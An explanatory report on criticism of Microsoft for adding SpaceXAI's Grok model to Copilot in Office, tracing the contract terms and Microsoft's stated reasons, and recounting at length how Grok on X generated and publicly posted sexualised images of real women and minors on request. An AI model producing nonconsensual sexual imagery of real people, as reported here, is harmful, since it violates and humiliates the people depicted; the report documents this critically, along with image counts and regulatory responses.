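# Criticism of Microsoft for adding Grok to Copilot after the nonconsensual sexual image scandal

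## What Microsoft added to Copilot in September 2026

On Saturday 12 September 2026, Microsoft began offering Grok, the AI model of Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, inside the Copilot assistant in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. *Microsoft Adds Grok to Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint* (Quintet, 2026) described the release as a preview meant to give Microsoft feedback. Critics objected to Microsoft taking on SpaceXAI as a supplier for its office software less than a year after a scandal over Grok's image tools. From late 2025, users had used those tools to make sexualised pictures of real people, including minors, without their consent. *Grok Bot versus Claude* (buckleyPLANET, 2026) reported that regulators including Ofcom in Britain, the European Commission and California's attorney general opened investigations, and that Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok outright.

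### The companies and the products

SpaceXAI was called xAI for most of its existence. It merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, early in 2026 and took its new name in July, according to *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026). In October, Musk said that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for a shift toward the term "Super Intelligence", according to *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026). SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), dated 12 October, use the new name, but the contracting company is still SpaceXAI LLC.

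Grok is the name of both the company's family of AI models and the chatbot that runs on them. Many people know the chatbot from X, Musk's social network, where users tag it under a post to ask whether the post is true. It can also talk aloud, search the web and make pictures and video. The picture and video generator, Grok Imagine, is separate from the models that produce text.

Microsoft added Grok to Microsoft 365 Copilot, one of several products it calls Copilot. Microsoft 365 Copilot is a paid assistant for organisations that works inside Word, Excel, PowerPoint and other work applications. An employee can ask it to draft a report, work through a spreadsheet or build a set of slides. Copilot passes the request to a language model, and Microsoft now buys those models from several suppliers. Grok became available through Microsoft's Frontier program, which lets customers try new Copilot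 features before general release.

### What a customer gets

Once an organisation has Grok, users who open Copilot in any of the three applications can choose Auto, GPT, Claude or Grok from a menu. GPT is OpenAI's family of models and Claude is Anthropic's. Auto lets Copilot choose the model. Windows Central's *Grok is officially inside Microsoft Word and Excel* describes this menu but does not specify whether Auto can send requests to Grok. Employers might well want to know, because if it can, workers using Auto could receive Grok's output without having chosen it.

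Microsoft announced the conditions in a post on its Tech Community site, *Expanding model choice in Copilot with Grok*. The handiest summary comes from Shintaku (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot adds SpaceXAI Grok models for Word, Excel, PowerPoint*, on a blog that carries the heading "Microsoft California" and refers to the company as "we". The user or the organisation must belong to the Frontier program. The user needs a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence. And an administrator must turn Grok on, because Microsoft supplies it switched off. (One early report, Punto Informatico's *Grok arriva in Word, Excel e PowerPoint, ma l'Europa resta fuori*, described the first users as holders of consumer accounts, which does not fit these conditions.)

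The switch is the same type that Microsoft built for Claude. Administrators find the Claude switch on a page listing outside AI providers, under the Copilot settings in the Microsoft 365 admin center. In March 2026, Microsoft told administrators that they would soon be able to assign Anthropic's and xAI's models to chosen users or groups, instead of only allowing or blocking a provider for the whole organisation.

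Grok stays off unless an organisation turns it on, which is a stricter default than Microsoft set for competing models in Copilot. Microsoft turned Claude on by default for most commercial customers outside Europe in January 2026. In July, it added models that OpenAI runs on its own systems and left the setting off for an initial period. After that, the models would come on automatically for eligible customers who did nothing, according to Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor*. Grok's stricter default may not mean much, because Claude also began as an option that administrators had to choose, and Microsoft changed the default later.

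Grok is also limited to Word, Excel and PowerPoint. It isn't available in Copilot Chat, the assistant's general chat window, and Shintaku writes that Microsoft is still evaluating uses there. Microsoft intends to make Grok more widely available as it studies how customers use it, and Windows Central expects a general release after the test, but neither gives a date.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced the addition in an X post quoted by Punto Informatico: "More model choice coming to Copilot. Welcome Grok!" Microsoft did not disclose at launch which version of Grok it had added. Punto Informatico considered Grok 4.6 most likely because SpaceXAI had released it about a month earlier, but found no confirmation. Neither Shintaku nor Windows Central mentions image generation among Grok's functions in Copilot.

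### From xAI's contract to Microsoft's

SpaceXAI also became a *subprocessor*, an outside company that handles customer data on Microsoft's behalf and under Microsoft's contract with the customer. For a company's lawyers, this matters more than the visible change to the menu. When someone asks Copilot to summarise a confidential budget, the figures may pass to the company that supplies the model, and a contract has to cover that transfer.

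In February 2026, Microsoft had already added a model called Grok 4.1 Fast to Copilot Studio, its tool for building AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks). In the announcement, *More choice, more flexibility*, Microsoft told customers that xAI hosted its models outside Microsoft-managed environments. Customers would deal with xAI independently of Microsoft, under xAI's enterprise terms and data protection addendum, but Microsoft promised that xAI would not retain customer data or train its models on it.

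Microsoft calls a supplier in that position an "independent processor". Customers lose several protections under such an arrangement. When Microsoft first offered Anthropic's models this way, it warned customers that its Product Terms (the general conditions for its software and services) and its data protection addendum did not apply. It also excluded its commitments on where data stays, its audit and compliance requirements, its service guarantees and its Customer Copyright Commitment, a promise to defend customers against copyright claims over what the AI produces. Shintaku describes the older Grok arrangement as "use at your own risk".

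Since September, Microsoft's Product Terms, its data protection addendum and the set of safeguards it sells as Enterprise Data Protection have covered Grok when a customer uses it in Word, Excel or PowerPoint. Shintaku's list of protections does not include the copyright commitment, which Microsoft extends to Claude. A customer with a complaint about how xAI handles its data can now hold Microsoft to its own contract, whereas in February the customer would have had to take the complaint to xAI.

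Microsoft says that to reach this status, a supplier must go through the Supplier Security and Privacy Assurance program, meet Microsoft's security, compliance and privacy requirements, and accept contractual oversight. The supplier may use customer data only to provide the service Microsoft hired it for, and Microsoft continues to monitor it afterwards.

These requirements mainly concern data handling. A company could meet them and still have a bad record on what its products generate for the public, which is the complaint against SpaceXAI. Subprocessor status therefore matters much more to a customer who fears that Grok will leak a contract than to one who objects to the supplier's conduct. Microsoft wrote in its February post that every model in Copilot Studio also goes through security, safety and quality evaluations before rollout, but the post includes no results for Grok.

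Shintaku warns that Microsoft's documentation page "Connect to SpaceXAI models" describes the older, independent arrangement for Copilot Studio, so anyone looking up the rules can easily find the wrong ones.

### Europe is left out of the preview

Frontier customers in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the European Free Trade Association (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland) cannot use Grok in Copilot during the preview. *Grok Models coming to M365 Copilot* (Quickenden, 2026) quotes Microsoft on this restriction, and Windows Central and Punto Informatico also report it.

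Microsoft lets administrators in those countries turn on Claude but not Grok. When Anthropic became a subprocessor, Microsoft left Claude off by default there but let administrators turn it on, even though Claude fell outside the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to process European customers' data within the region. By June 2026, Microsoft had added a separate setting for Claude in the Office applications, on by default for European and British organisations that had joined after 25 March. From 9 December 2026, according to ChangePilot's *Microsoft 365 December 2026 Updates*, Microsoft turns Claude on for every organisation in the EU, EFTA and the UK that has not made a choice, and moves the processing for EU and EFTA customers inside the boundary.

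Quickenden, Windows Central and Punto Informatico give no reason for the exclusion, and none of them connects it to the investigations into Grok that Ofcom and the European Commission had opened. Microsoft had also limited Grok in Copilot Studio to customers in the United States, and in February it explained only that "readiness evaluations" were under way for other regions. Rules on where data may travel could explain some of the delay, although they did not stop Microsoft from offering Claude to Europeans who asked for it.

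### Grok's route into Microsoft products

Word was a late stop for Grok. Microsoft had been adding its models to other products for more than a year:

- May 2025: Microsoft adds Grok models to Azure AI Foundry, its platform for developers who want to build software on a choice of AI models. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Adds Musk’s Grok Models to Azure AI Foundry, Risks OpenAI’s Disapproval* noted at the time that Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, unprompted, just the week before.
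- September 2025: Grok 4 joins the same platform, as Microsoft (2025) announced.
- February 2026: Grok 4.1 Fast arrives in Copilot Studio, for customers in the United States whose administrators opt in. PupuWeb reproduces the notice that Microsoft sent to administrators on 19 February.
- August 2026: Grok 4.6 becomes available in GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for programmers, according to Enterprise DNA.
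- September 2026: Grok enters Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint.

Microsoft added Grok to Azure AI Foundry and GitHub Copilot in 2025, before the image scandal, so the original objections to those deals could not have been about it. The Copilot Studio release came after the scandal broke, so September 2026 was not the first time Microsoft expanded its business with Grok's maker knowing about the scandal. The September release did reach a new audience, because the earlier products are for people who write software or build agents, while Word, Excel and PowerPoint are for nearly everyone with a desk job.

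### SpaceXAI's own add-ins

SpaceXAI also offers its own Grok add-ins for the same three applications, separate from the Grok in Copilot. The company released them in June 2026, when it was still called xAI. Hale (2026) covered the Excel version in July in *SpaceXAI has built a Microsoft Excel Grok plug-in, for some reason*. Users install the add-ins from Microsoft Marketplace, which lists SpaceXAI as the publisher of the Word version. Installation is free, but the PowerPoint add-in works only with a paid Grok plan (Roboin, *xAI brings Grok to PowerPoint*, 2026).

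The add-ins open a chat pane beside the document. xAI advertises that the Word version can search the web and X, and draft text from a user's recent emails or from files in SharePoint and Google Drive. The PowerPoint version can also generate images, according to xAI's *Introducing Grok for PowerPoint*.

Customers who use Grok through the PowerPoint add-in pay SpaceXAI for it and do not select it from Copilot's model menu. An image made with the add-in is therefore not evidence of what Copilot permits, even if both tools were open in the same window. Likewise, an administrator's decision to leave Grok switched off in Copilot does not cover the add-in.

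### Availability since September

In early December 2026, Grok in Word, Excel and PowerPoint still seems to have been a preview that was closed to Europe. In mid-November, buckleyPLANET described a rollout that had started with Frontier customers and reported no general release. ChangePilot's table of Microsoft 365 changes for December, published on December 2, includes the new default for Claude but has no entry for Grok. The table is weak evidence because a monthly selection of updates can miss things.

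## How Grok came to produce sexual images of real people without consent

The images came from Grok's picture tools on X and in xAI's app and website, not from any Microsoft product. The first reports appeared in May 2025, two months after X users could first call up Grok by tagging it in a reply. *Asking Grok* (2026), a study of how people used that feature, dates its launch to 7 March 2025.

### The first reports, May 2025

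Maiberg (2025), in *Grok AI allegedly misused to ‘Remove Clothes’ from women’s photos on X*, reported that Kolina Koltai, a researcher at the investigative outlet Bellingcat, had spotted users replying to photos that women had posted on X and asking Grok to undress the women. Grok would answer in the same thread with an altered picture of the woman in a bikini or lingerie, or sometimes with a link to a separate chat that produced the picture. It rejected requests for full nudity. In one case it refused with a remark about privacy and consent, although it had already altered the same woman's photo so that she seemed to be wearing only underwear.

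Newcombe's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect* reported that dozens of users appeared to be doing this and that the practice seems to have caught on first in Kenya. When the South African activist Phumzile Van Damme asked Grok for an explanation, its reply attributed the problem to "a gap in our safeguards" and promised a review of policies. Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes* reported that Grok refused similar requests on photos posted after 7 May.

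Journalists had publicly documented this misuse of Grok more than seven months before the scandal. In May, Grok was refusing at least the plainest requests, but by December it was no longer refusing such requests.

### "Spicy" mode and the August warning

On 4 August 2025, xAI released Grok Imagine, which offered four options for turning a generated picture into a video, including one called "Spicy". Jess Weatherbed, a journalist at The Verge, tried "Spicy" the next day and got topless videos of Taylor Swift on her first attempt, without asking for nudity. RAINN, the largest American organisation against sexual violence, published *Grok’s ‘Spicy’ AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse*.

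Fifteen consumer, privacy and child-safety groups then asked state attorneys general, federal prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. In their letter, the Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025), they objected to the age check, among other things. On phones, it asked for a year of birth and had 2000 already filled in. The product did not offer the spicy option for real photos that users uploaded when the groups tested it on 11 August. They considered this flimsy protection because xAI could lift the limit at any time, and they expected "a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes" if it did.

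They correctly predicted a flood of these images, but it came mainly from Grok's public account on X rather than from spicy videos. Winters (2026) explains the difference in *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok*, a follow-up letter for the Consumer Federation of America. In August, the feature was in a standalone app that made it somewhat harder to use real photos. By the new year, Grok's account was making such images on command in a public feed.

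### The surge at the end of December

Requests to undress people increased throughout December, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that investigates technology platforms. On 28 December, Grok generated and shared a sexualised picture of two girls, estimated in a later post on its account to be 12 to 16 years old.

Around the same time, X added a second way to alter photos, an "edit image" button that gave the people pictured no say in its use. The button appeared in late December and complaints of abuse followed, according to The Standard's *Grok under fire after complaints it undressed minors in photos*. Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) dates Musk's announcement of the feature to 29 December and describes it as one-click editing of any image on the platform.

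On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body superimposed on it. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that Grok's account had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December, about fourteen times as many. Musk's posts probably helped, but the button was two days old and the trend was already growing, so the count can't show how much of the increase he caused.

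Julie Yukari, a 31-year-old musician in Rio de Janeiro, posted a photo of herself just before midnight, in a red dress and in bed with her black cat. The next day she saw notifications that strangers were asking Grok to put her in a bikini, and she assumed the chatbot would not do it. *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* (Reuters, 2026) quotes her as saying, "I was naive." Pictures Grok had made of her nearly naked were soon circulating on X.

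Reuters also counted 102 public requests for Grok to put people in bikinis, all made within ten minutes around midday on 2 January. Most of the targets were young women. Grok complied fully in at least 21 cases and partly in seven more. It may have complied more often, since most of the requests had disappeared from X within 90 minutes.

### Why the design spread the abuse

Software that undresses people in photos had existed for years, but mostly on niche websites and Telegram channels, and using it took some effort or money. Grok let users alter a woman's photo directly on X, without saving it and uploading it elsewhere, and this was free until the second week of January. Grok then automatically posted the result in a reply under the woman's post, where her friends and followers would see it.

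Making a picture with Grok on X also distributed it, whereas with a private tool any further harm depends on whether the user shares the picture. AI Forensics puts the audience that could be reached with one click at more than 500 million users. The companies that made Grok and ran X had the same owner, so Grok did not come from an outside supplier that X had failed to monitor.

Public replies also drew in more people, since each successful request showed other users what to type. When Yukari protested on X, copycats began asking Grok for more explicit pictures of her. In *Grok Unleashed*, a study for AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) found teenagers, mostly girls, who had posted pictures of themselves with a harmless request to Grok. Men replied asking for sexual versions, and Grok complied in every case Bouchaud lists.

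Simple requests were enough to produce the images, so users did not have to trick the system. This weakens the defence that a few determined abusers had found a flaw in it. It also explains why, in May, Maiberg considered the feature particularly bad, even though Grok then stopped at underwear and ordinary "nudify" apps produce full nudity.

Most of the targets were not famous, and public figures appeared in only 6% of the images that Bouchaud collected. On 5 January, one woman wrote "I didn't give you my permission" under a sexualised picture of herself, in a post that Conger and colleagues quote. She wanted it deleted immediately. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, found that users had altered a photo of her as a child, and she sued xAI in mid-January. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reported that Grok had put a bikini on the body of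 Renée Good, whom an immigration agent had killed in Minneapolis on 7 January.

Yukari told Reuters that she wanted to hide, and that she was "feeling shame for a body that is not even mine".

### How many images

Because Grok posted its pictures publicly, outsiders could count them. Bouchaud published the first large sample on 5 January. Two days later, Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a one-day count by Genevieve Oh, who researches deepfakes (realistic synthetic images of real people). The two largest estimates came out on 22 January, one from the New York Times and the other from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains the CCDH's method.

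| Count | Period | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud, for AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | 53% contained people in minimal attire; 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger |
| Oh, in Bloomberg Law | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | Images posted by Grok's account | About 6,700 an hour were sexually suggestive or "nudifying" |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | At least 41% of 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women |
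| CCDH, in Engadget | 11 days from 29 December | 20,000, chosen at random | 65% of 4.6 million, or about 3 million, were sexualised; about 23,000 of these showed children |

At least three of the four counts relied on AI models to classify the images. Bouchaud used Google's Gemini to identify whether each image showed a person, how old the person looked, and whether they wore minimal attire such as underwear or a bikini. A manual check of 100 images gave the same proportions. The Times used one model to pick out images with women in them and a second to classify those images as sexual or not. Reporters then reviewed a selection by hand. The CCDH used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, according to Red Hot Cyber, and the model scored 95% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed images and false alarms. People then checked every image the model had flagged as showing a child.

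The gap between 1.8 million and 3 million comes at least partly from definitions. The Times counted only women and called its estimate conservative. The CCDH included men and children, and its definition covered sexual poses, sexual fluids and any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, so an ordinary beach picture would count. The two estimates are therefore compatible. The Times reached a similar order of magnitude with its own data and models, which is useful because the CCDH is not neutral about Musk, who sued it in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, and his appeal was pending in January.

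The CCDH did not look at the requests behind the images, so its 3 million figure mixes altered photos of real people with pictures that Grok invented from a text description. It therefore doesn't measure consent or count victims. Bouchaud's figures on requests suggest that altered photos of other people were a large part of the total. 95% of the posts that tagged Grok were replies, and in 97.5% of those replies, someone else had written the original post. But that sample included people asking Grok ordinary questions, and only about a quarter of the posts or somewhat more were requests for images. The narrowest estimate came from Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content. On 31 December, it found roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it was watching, while the CCDH's average for the whole of X was 190 sexualised images a minute.

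The figures for children require the most caution. The CCDH's estimate of 23,338 is based on 101 images in a sample of 20,000, according to a table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. With so few cases, chance alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, before counting any mistakes about age. Age is hard to judge from a synthetic picture, which is presumably why the CCDH had people confirm that the subjects were clearly minors. Bouchaud's 2% is not directly comparable because it includes young people who were fully dressed. Within that 2%, a manual check found 30 images of young or very young women and girls in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample.

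Neither study sorted its images by whether they met a legal definition of child sexual abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works against child sexual abuse online, reported worse material in *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026). Its researchers found users of a dark web forum sharing what the foundation called criminal imagery, including topless pictures of underage girls. The users said they had made it with Grok. The foundation's finding is strong evidence that the images were criminal, but the link to Grok rests on the users' word.

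All four counts in the table cover only what Grok posted on X, so they almost certainly understate the total. They leave out pictures that people made privately in the Grok app or on its website, which could be much more explicit. AI Forensics looked at two thousand conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, some of it involving people who may have been minors. The group does not explain how it selected the conversations, so that proportion may not hold for Grok's users in general.

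### What xAI, X and governments did in January

Musk first reacted publicly on 2 January, when he posted laugh-cry emojis in response to bikini edits of famous people, including himself. When journalists asked xAI for comment, they got the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies".

The same day, a post on Grok's account read, "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". ArcaMax quotes another post from the account that apologized for the picture of the two girls and called the incident "a failure in safeguards". News reports treated these posts as admissions by the company, but a chatbot writes the account's posts, and it is unclear whether anyone at xAI wrote or approved these. The chatbot's similar promise in May had not prevented the images.

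The companies held users responsible. Musk wrote on 3 January that people who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. X's Safety account repeated this, adding that X removes illegal content, permanently suspends accounts and works with the police where necessary. Winters rejected this position two days later, telling regulators that the images resulted from "foreseeable and purposeful choices by individuals at the company". The May reports and the August letter make it hard to dispute that the images were foreseeable. Whether the choices were purposeful is harder to establish from outside, although X added an editing button that didn't require the consent of the person pictured, and kept the feature open to everyone for more than a week after the complaints began.

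Governments responded quickly. French ministers reported the content to prosecutors on 2 January, and India gave X 72 hours to report on what it was doing. By 6 January, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had made "urgent contact" with X and xAI, and politicians or officials in Poland, Malaysia and Brazil had condemned the images or called for action, according to Chan (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, rejected the product's "spicy" label for its adult content: "This is not spicy. This is illegal." On 8 January, the Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents on Grok until the end of 2026.

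X made its first real change on 8 or 9 January (accounts differ by a day), when it limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. The number of images fell considerably, but people who did not pay could still use the edit button and the separate Grok app and website. AI Forensics found that verified users had made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards, and it accused X of having "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability".

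That weekend Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok until it had effective safeguards, according to *The Grok Nudify Controversy* from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on Monday 12 January. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced one into xAI on 14 January. Musk said that day that he knew of no naked underage images from Grok, "literally zero". His denial covered only naked images, but most of the reports about children concerned bikinis and transparent clothing.

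Later on 14 January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The rule applied to paying subscribers too, according to The Standard's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash*. In samples from 13 and 14 January, AI Forensics found people in minimal attire in fewer than 10% of Grok's images on X, down from about half at the turn of the year. The timing suggests that X had begun to tighten its filters before it announced the rule.

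Conger and colleagues found that Grok now mostly ignored requests to put women in bikinis but still dressed them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions also did not cover the app or the website, where users could still generate sexual content in private. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still accessible on X. Even where X had removed a post, the image still opened from its direct link.

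Twenty-eight women's groups and other advocacy organisations asked Apple and Google, which distributed Grok through their app stores, to remove both Grok and X. Neither company had done so by 22 January. Engadget pointed out that both companies' policies ban such apps and that both had removed similar "nudifying" apps from other developers.

The national blocks did not last long. The Philippines imposed one on 16 January and lifted it on 21 January, after xAI agreed to remove certain tools. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February.

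In late January, a bipartisan group of 35 American state attorneys general, led by those of Connecticut, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Utah, wrote to xAI. They acknowledged the company's recent steps, asked it to do more and demanded specific information. Like the consumer groups, they traced the problem to xAI's product decisions, including the spicy mode and its marketing, according to State AG Report's *AGs Demand xAI Do More to Stop Grok Deepfakes*. The European Commission, which had promised in mid-January to assess whether X's changes worked, announced its own investigation on 26 January.

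## Microsoft's case for offering Grok

Microsoft's main reason for adding Grok to Copilot was customer choice. Windows Central's *Grok is now in Microsoft Copilot* quotes the September announcement, in which the company described a "multi-model strategy" that offers "leading AI models while maintaining the trusted Copilot experience". This reasoning would apply to any good model from any supplier, and Microsoft had justified adding Claude a year earlier in much the same way.

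### The reasons Microsoft gave in September 2026

The case for choice is that models have different strengths, and the best one for spreadsheets in June may fall behind by September. An organisation whose work is built around one supplier's assistant can't easily follow those changes. With several models in Copilot, staff can try another one without leaving Word, and their employer doesn't have to buy a new product. The News International's *Microsoft adds grok models to Copilot across Word, Excel and PowerPoint* (2026) paraphrases Microsoft's aim as bringing customers the industry's latest AI, adapted to business goals.

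The "trusted Copilot experience" seems to mean that Microsoft changes the model but keeps everything around it. Anderson (2026) reported in *Microsoft Copilot Brings Grok Into the Fold* that Microsoft stressed Grok in Copilot would not behave like Grok on X. Microsoft's system prompts (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request) and guardrails (filters and other limits on output) would remove the irreverent tone. Windows Central makes the same point without attributing it to Microsoft. However, a promise about tone does not cover sexual images, which are a much more serious matter.

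Microsoft also pointed out that administrators decide whether their organisation gets Grok. According to Quintet, Microsoft says administrators keep control over the data that SpaceXAI's models process. This is probably the most persuasive of the reasons Microsoft gave in September, because an employer who objects to SpaceXAI doesn't have to do anything to avoid Grok.

The release is also provisional. Microsoft said it would consider feedback, usage and overall product fit before bringing Grok to more of Copilot, so it could still drop the model before most customers see it. But these criteria all concern how well the product does, so Grok could meet them if customers like it and use it a lot, whatever SpaceXAI does elsewhere.

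Microsoft added that models go through testing, safety validation and Responsible AI reviews (checks under its internal rules for AI) before customers get them.

### What Microsoft said about earlier releases

Microsoft had made a similar claim about security, safety and quality evaluations in a February 2026 post about adding Grok 4.1 Fast to Copilot Studio. It also said that the model generates text and that Copilot Studio does not support making images with it. PupuWeb's *xAI Grok 4.1 Fast now available in Copilot Studio* (2026), which reproduces the notice to administrators, also calls the model text-only and gives "model choice and flexibility" as the benefit.

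The text-only limit is more relevant to concerns about Grok's images than a promise about tone. But Microsoft set that limit for one model in one product, and Word, Excel and PowerPoint may use a different version of Grok.

There is some evidence that Microsoft's reviews can hold up a release. In July 2025, Grok posted pro-Hitler messages on X as Microsoft was preparing to offer Grok 4 on Azure AI Foundry. Microsoft spent the month red-teaming the model, which means attacking it to find safety problems. *Microsoft is cautiously onboarding Grok 4 following Hitler concerns*, a news report from that August, quoted a source who called some of the early results "very ugly". Microsoft kept Grok 4 in a private preview, and Dataconomy's *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview* (2025) said a broad release was unlikely in the near future.

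Microsoft added Grok 4 to the platform the following month. The episode helps Microsoft's case, because the company had a commercial reason to release the model immediately and didn't. It is weaker evidence about Microsoft's standards, because outsiders don't know how much Grok 4 had improved by September 2025 or what result would have kept it off the platform altogether. Microsoft wrote in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) that it had since strengthened its pre-release reviews.

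Microsoft's talk of choice dates from September 2025, when it added Claude and announced that it was "expanding the models that power Microsoft 365 Copilot" (Microsoft, 2025). Kelly reported in *Satya Nadella says ‘our multi-model approach goes beyond choice’* that Nadella made a larger claim on X, writing that the aim was to bring Copilot "the best AI from across the industry", tuned for work. That is a claim about quality, and it requires Microsoft to decide which models are good enough to include.

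### What Nadella and Musk said in public

Nadella welcomed Grok in a brief, cheerful post in September 2026. *Elon Musk welcomes Grok integration into Microsoft Copilot* (Mullick, 2026) reports that Musk replied, "Grok available in Microsoft Copilot", and then wrote that his Excel spreadsheets and PowerPoint presentations would be "10 times better" with it. Musk offered no measurement for the figure, which reads as salesmanship.

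Musk had been more candid the day before the announcement, when he postponed the next version, Grok 4.7. In a post that Quintet quotes, he wrote that the model gave up on hard tasks too early and "isn't yet sufficiently rigorous in checking its work". He was describing an unfinished model, so the remark is not evidence about the Grok that Copilot users received.

Musk and Nadella had also appeared together in May 2025, when Microsoft first agreed to host Grok, in a recorded conversation at Build, Microsoft's developer conference. O'Brien (2025), in *Elon Musk is suing Microsoft*, reported that Musk did not address the previous week's controversy over "white genocide". Musk called honesty the "best policy" for AI safety and said, "We have and will make mistakes", but that the company aimed to correct them very quickly. Nadella told him it was "fantastic" to have him there.

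### No statement on the image scandal

No statement from Microsoft about the sexual image scandal was found, either in coverage of the September announcement or in reply to a reporter's question. Windows Central, Quintet and Mullick covered the launch without mentioning the scandal. *Microsoft incorpora los modelos de inteligencia artificial Grok a Copilot* (2026), in the Argentine newspaper La Capital de Mar del Plata, mentioned the images and a lawsuit in California that accuses xAI of knowingly profiting from the features used to make them. The article included no response from Microsoft and did not report having asked for one.

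This may mean that Microsoft avoided the subject, or only that few reporters raised it. Microsoft has avoided speaking on the record about Grok before. When Dataconomy reported on Grok 4 in August 2025, a month after the pro-Hitler posts, the company declined to give a statement attributable to a named spokesperson.

Nadella had another opportunity to discuss Grok in November 2026 at Ignite, Microsoft's conference for business customers. Constantin's (2026) summary of his talk with reporters afterwards, in *Microsoft launches Office in Copilot, with Word, Excel and PowerPoint*, mentions artificial general intelligence, whether Claude is conscious and the future of Nvidia's chief executive, but not Grok. In the keynote, Nadella asked how anyone could trust such powerful technology and answered that "by definition, you can't". Microsoft was launching an initiative with 40 organisations to build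 open standards for checking what AI models do. His answer fits the September case, in which Microsoft asks customers to trust Copilot and its checks more than the model inside it.

### The commercial reasons

Analysts and journalists have suggested motives that Microsoft doesn't mention in its announcements. Several were writing about Claude before Grok was added to Copilot, so their explanations may not fully apply to Grok.

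Commentators usually suggest that Microsoft wants to depend less on OpenAI, whose models originally powered Copilot. When Microsoft added Claude to Copilot, the independent analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2025) relayed other reports that Microsoft's own tests had found Claude better than GPT and that the company wanted protection against relying too heavily on OpenAI. The headline of Okemwa's *Microsoft adds Anthropic AI to Copilot 365* also points to cost, because Microsoft had called OpenAI's GPT-4 "too slow and expensive". Mullick applies the point about dependence to Grok.

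This motive probably explains Claude better than it explains Grok. By September 2026, Microsoft already had a second major supplier in Copilot, and in November it launched new models of its own. According to ChangePilot's *OpenAI as a Copilot subprocessor*, Microsoft had also listed OpenAI as a subprocessor in June, which put models that OpenAI runs itself under the same type of contract as Claude. A third outside supplier would still help Microsoft negotiate prices, but adding Claude mattered more.

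Having another supplier can also keep Copilot working when one fails. Windows Central lists protection against outages among the benefits of Grok, and buckleyPLANET reported in November that Claude had been struggling to meet demand. For now, most Copilot customers would get no help from Grok in an outage, because it is available in only three applications and only to organisations in the Frontier program that have turned it on.

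Price is a more specific attraction. AI companies charge developers by the token, a fragment of text that averages a little less than a word. Prices for Grok 4.6 started at $2 per million input tokens in August, according to buckleyPLANET. Microsoft's developer platform listed the older Grok 4.1 Fast at $0.20 per million input tokens, a tenth of that, and $0.50 per million output tokens.

These are the prices developers pay, and what Microsoft pays SpaceXAI is not known. The low prices still help explain the deal. Copilot users pay for a licence, and each request they send costs Microsoft money, so the savings from a cheap, capable model would go to Microsoft first.

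Grok was a capable model by the summer. buckleyPLANET cites a VentureBeat report that Grok 4.6 ranked roughly third at its August launch on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Grok 4.7 came out after the Copilot announcement. Deutscher (2026) reported the launch on 21 September in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, although buckleyPLANET puts it in October. Microsoft did not name the Grok model it used in Copilot, so neither version's results can safely be applied to it. Competitors also kept releasing new models through the autumn, so Grok's August ranking is weak evidence of how it compared in November.

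buckleyPLANET considers Grok's live access to posts on X its one feature that nobody else can copy. That would be useful to someone in marketing or communications, but it is unclear whether Grok has this access inside Copilot.

Finally, Microsoft wants to sell customers every important model. Dataconomy described its ambition in 2025 as becoming a premier host for AI models, and Mullick sees the same strategy in Copilot. On this view, Grok doesn't have to be the best model at anything to be worth offering, because some customers would go elsewhere if it were missing.

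Musk's own company has since begun to mix suppliers. In October he said that its Grok Bot would use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the image generator Midjourney and the music generator Suno, choosing "whatever is most likely to give you the best outcome" (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). So Microsoft is not unusual in offering a competitor's model alongside the ones it already has.

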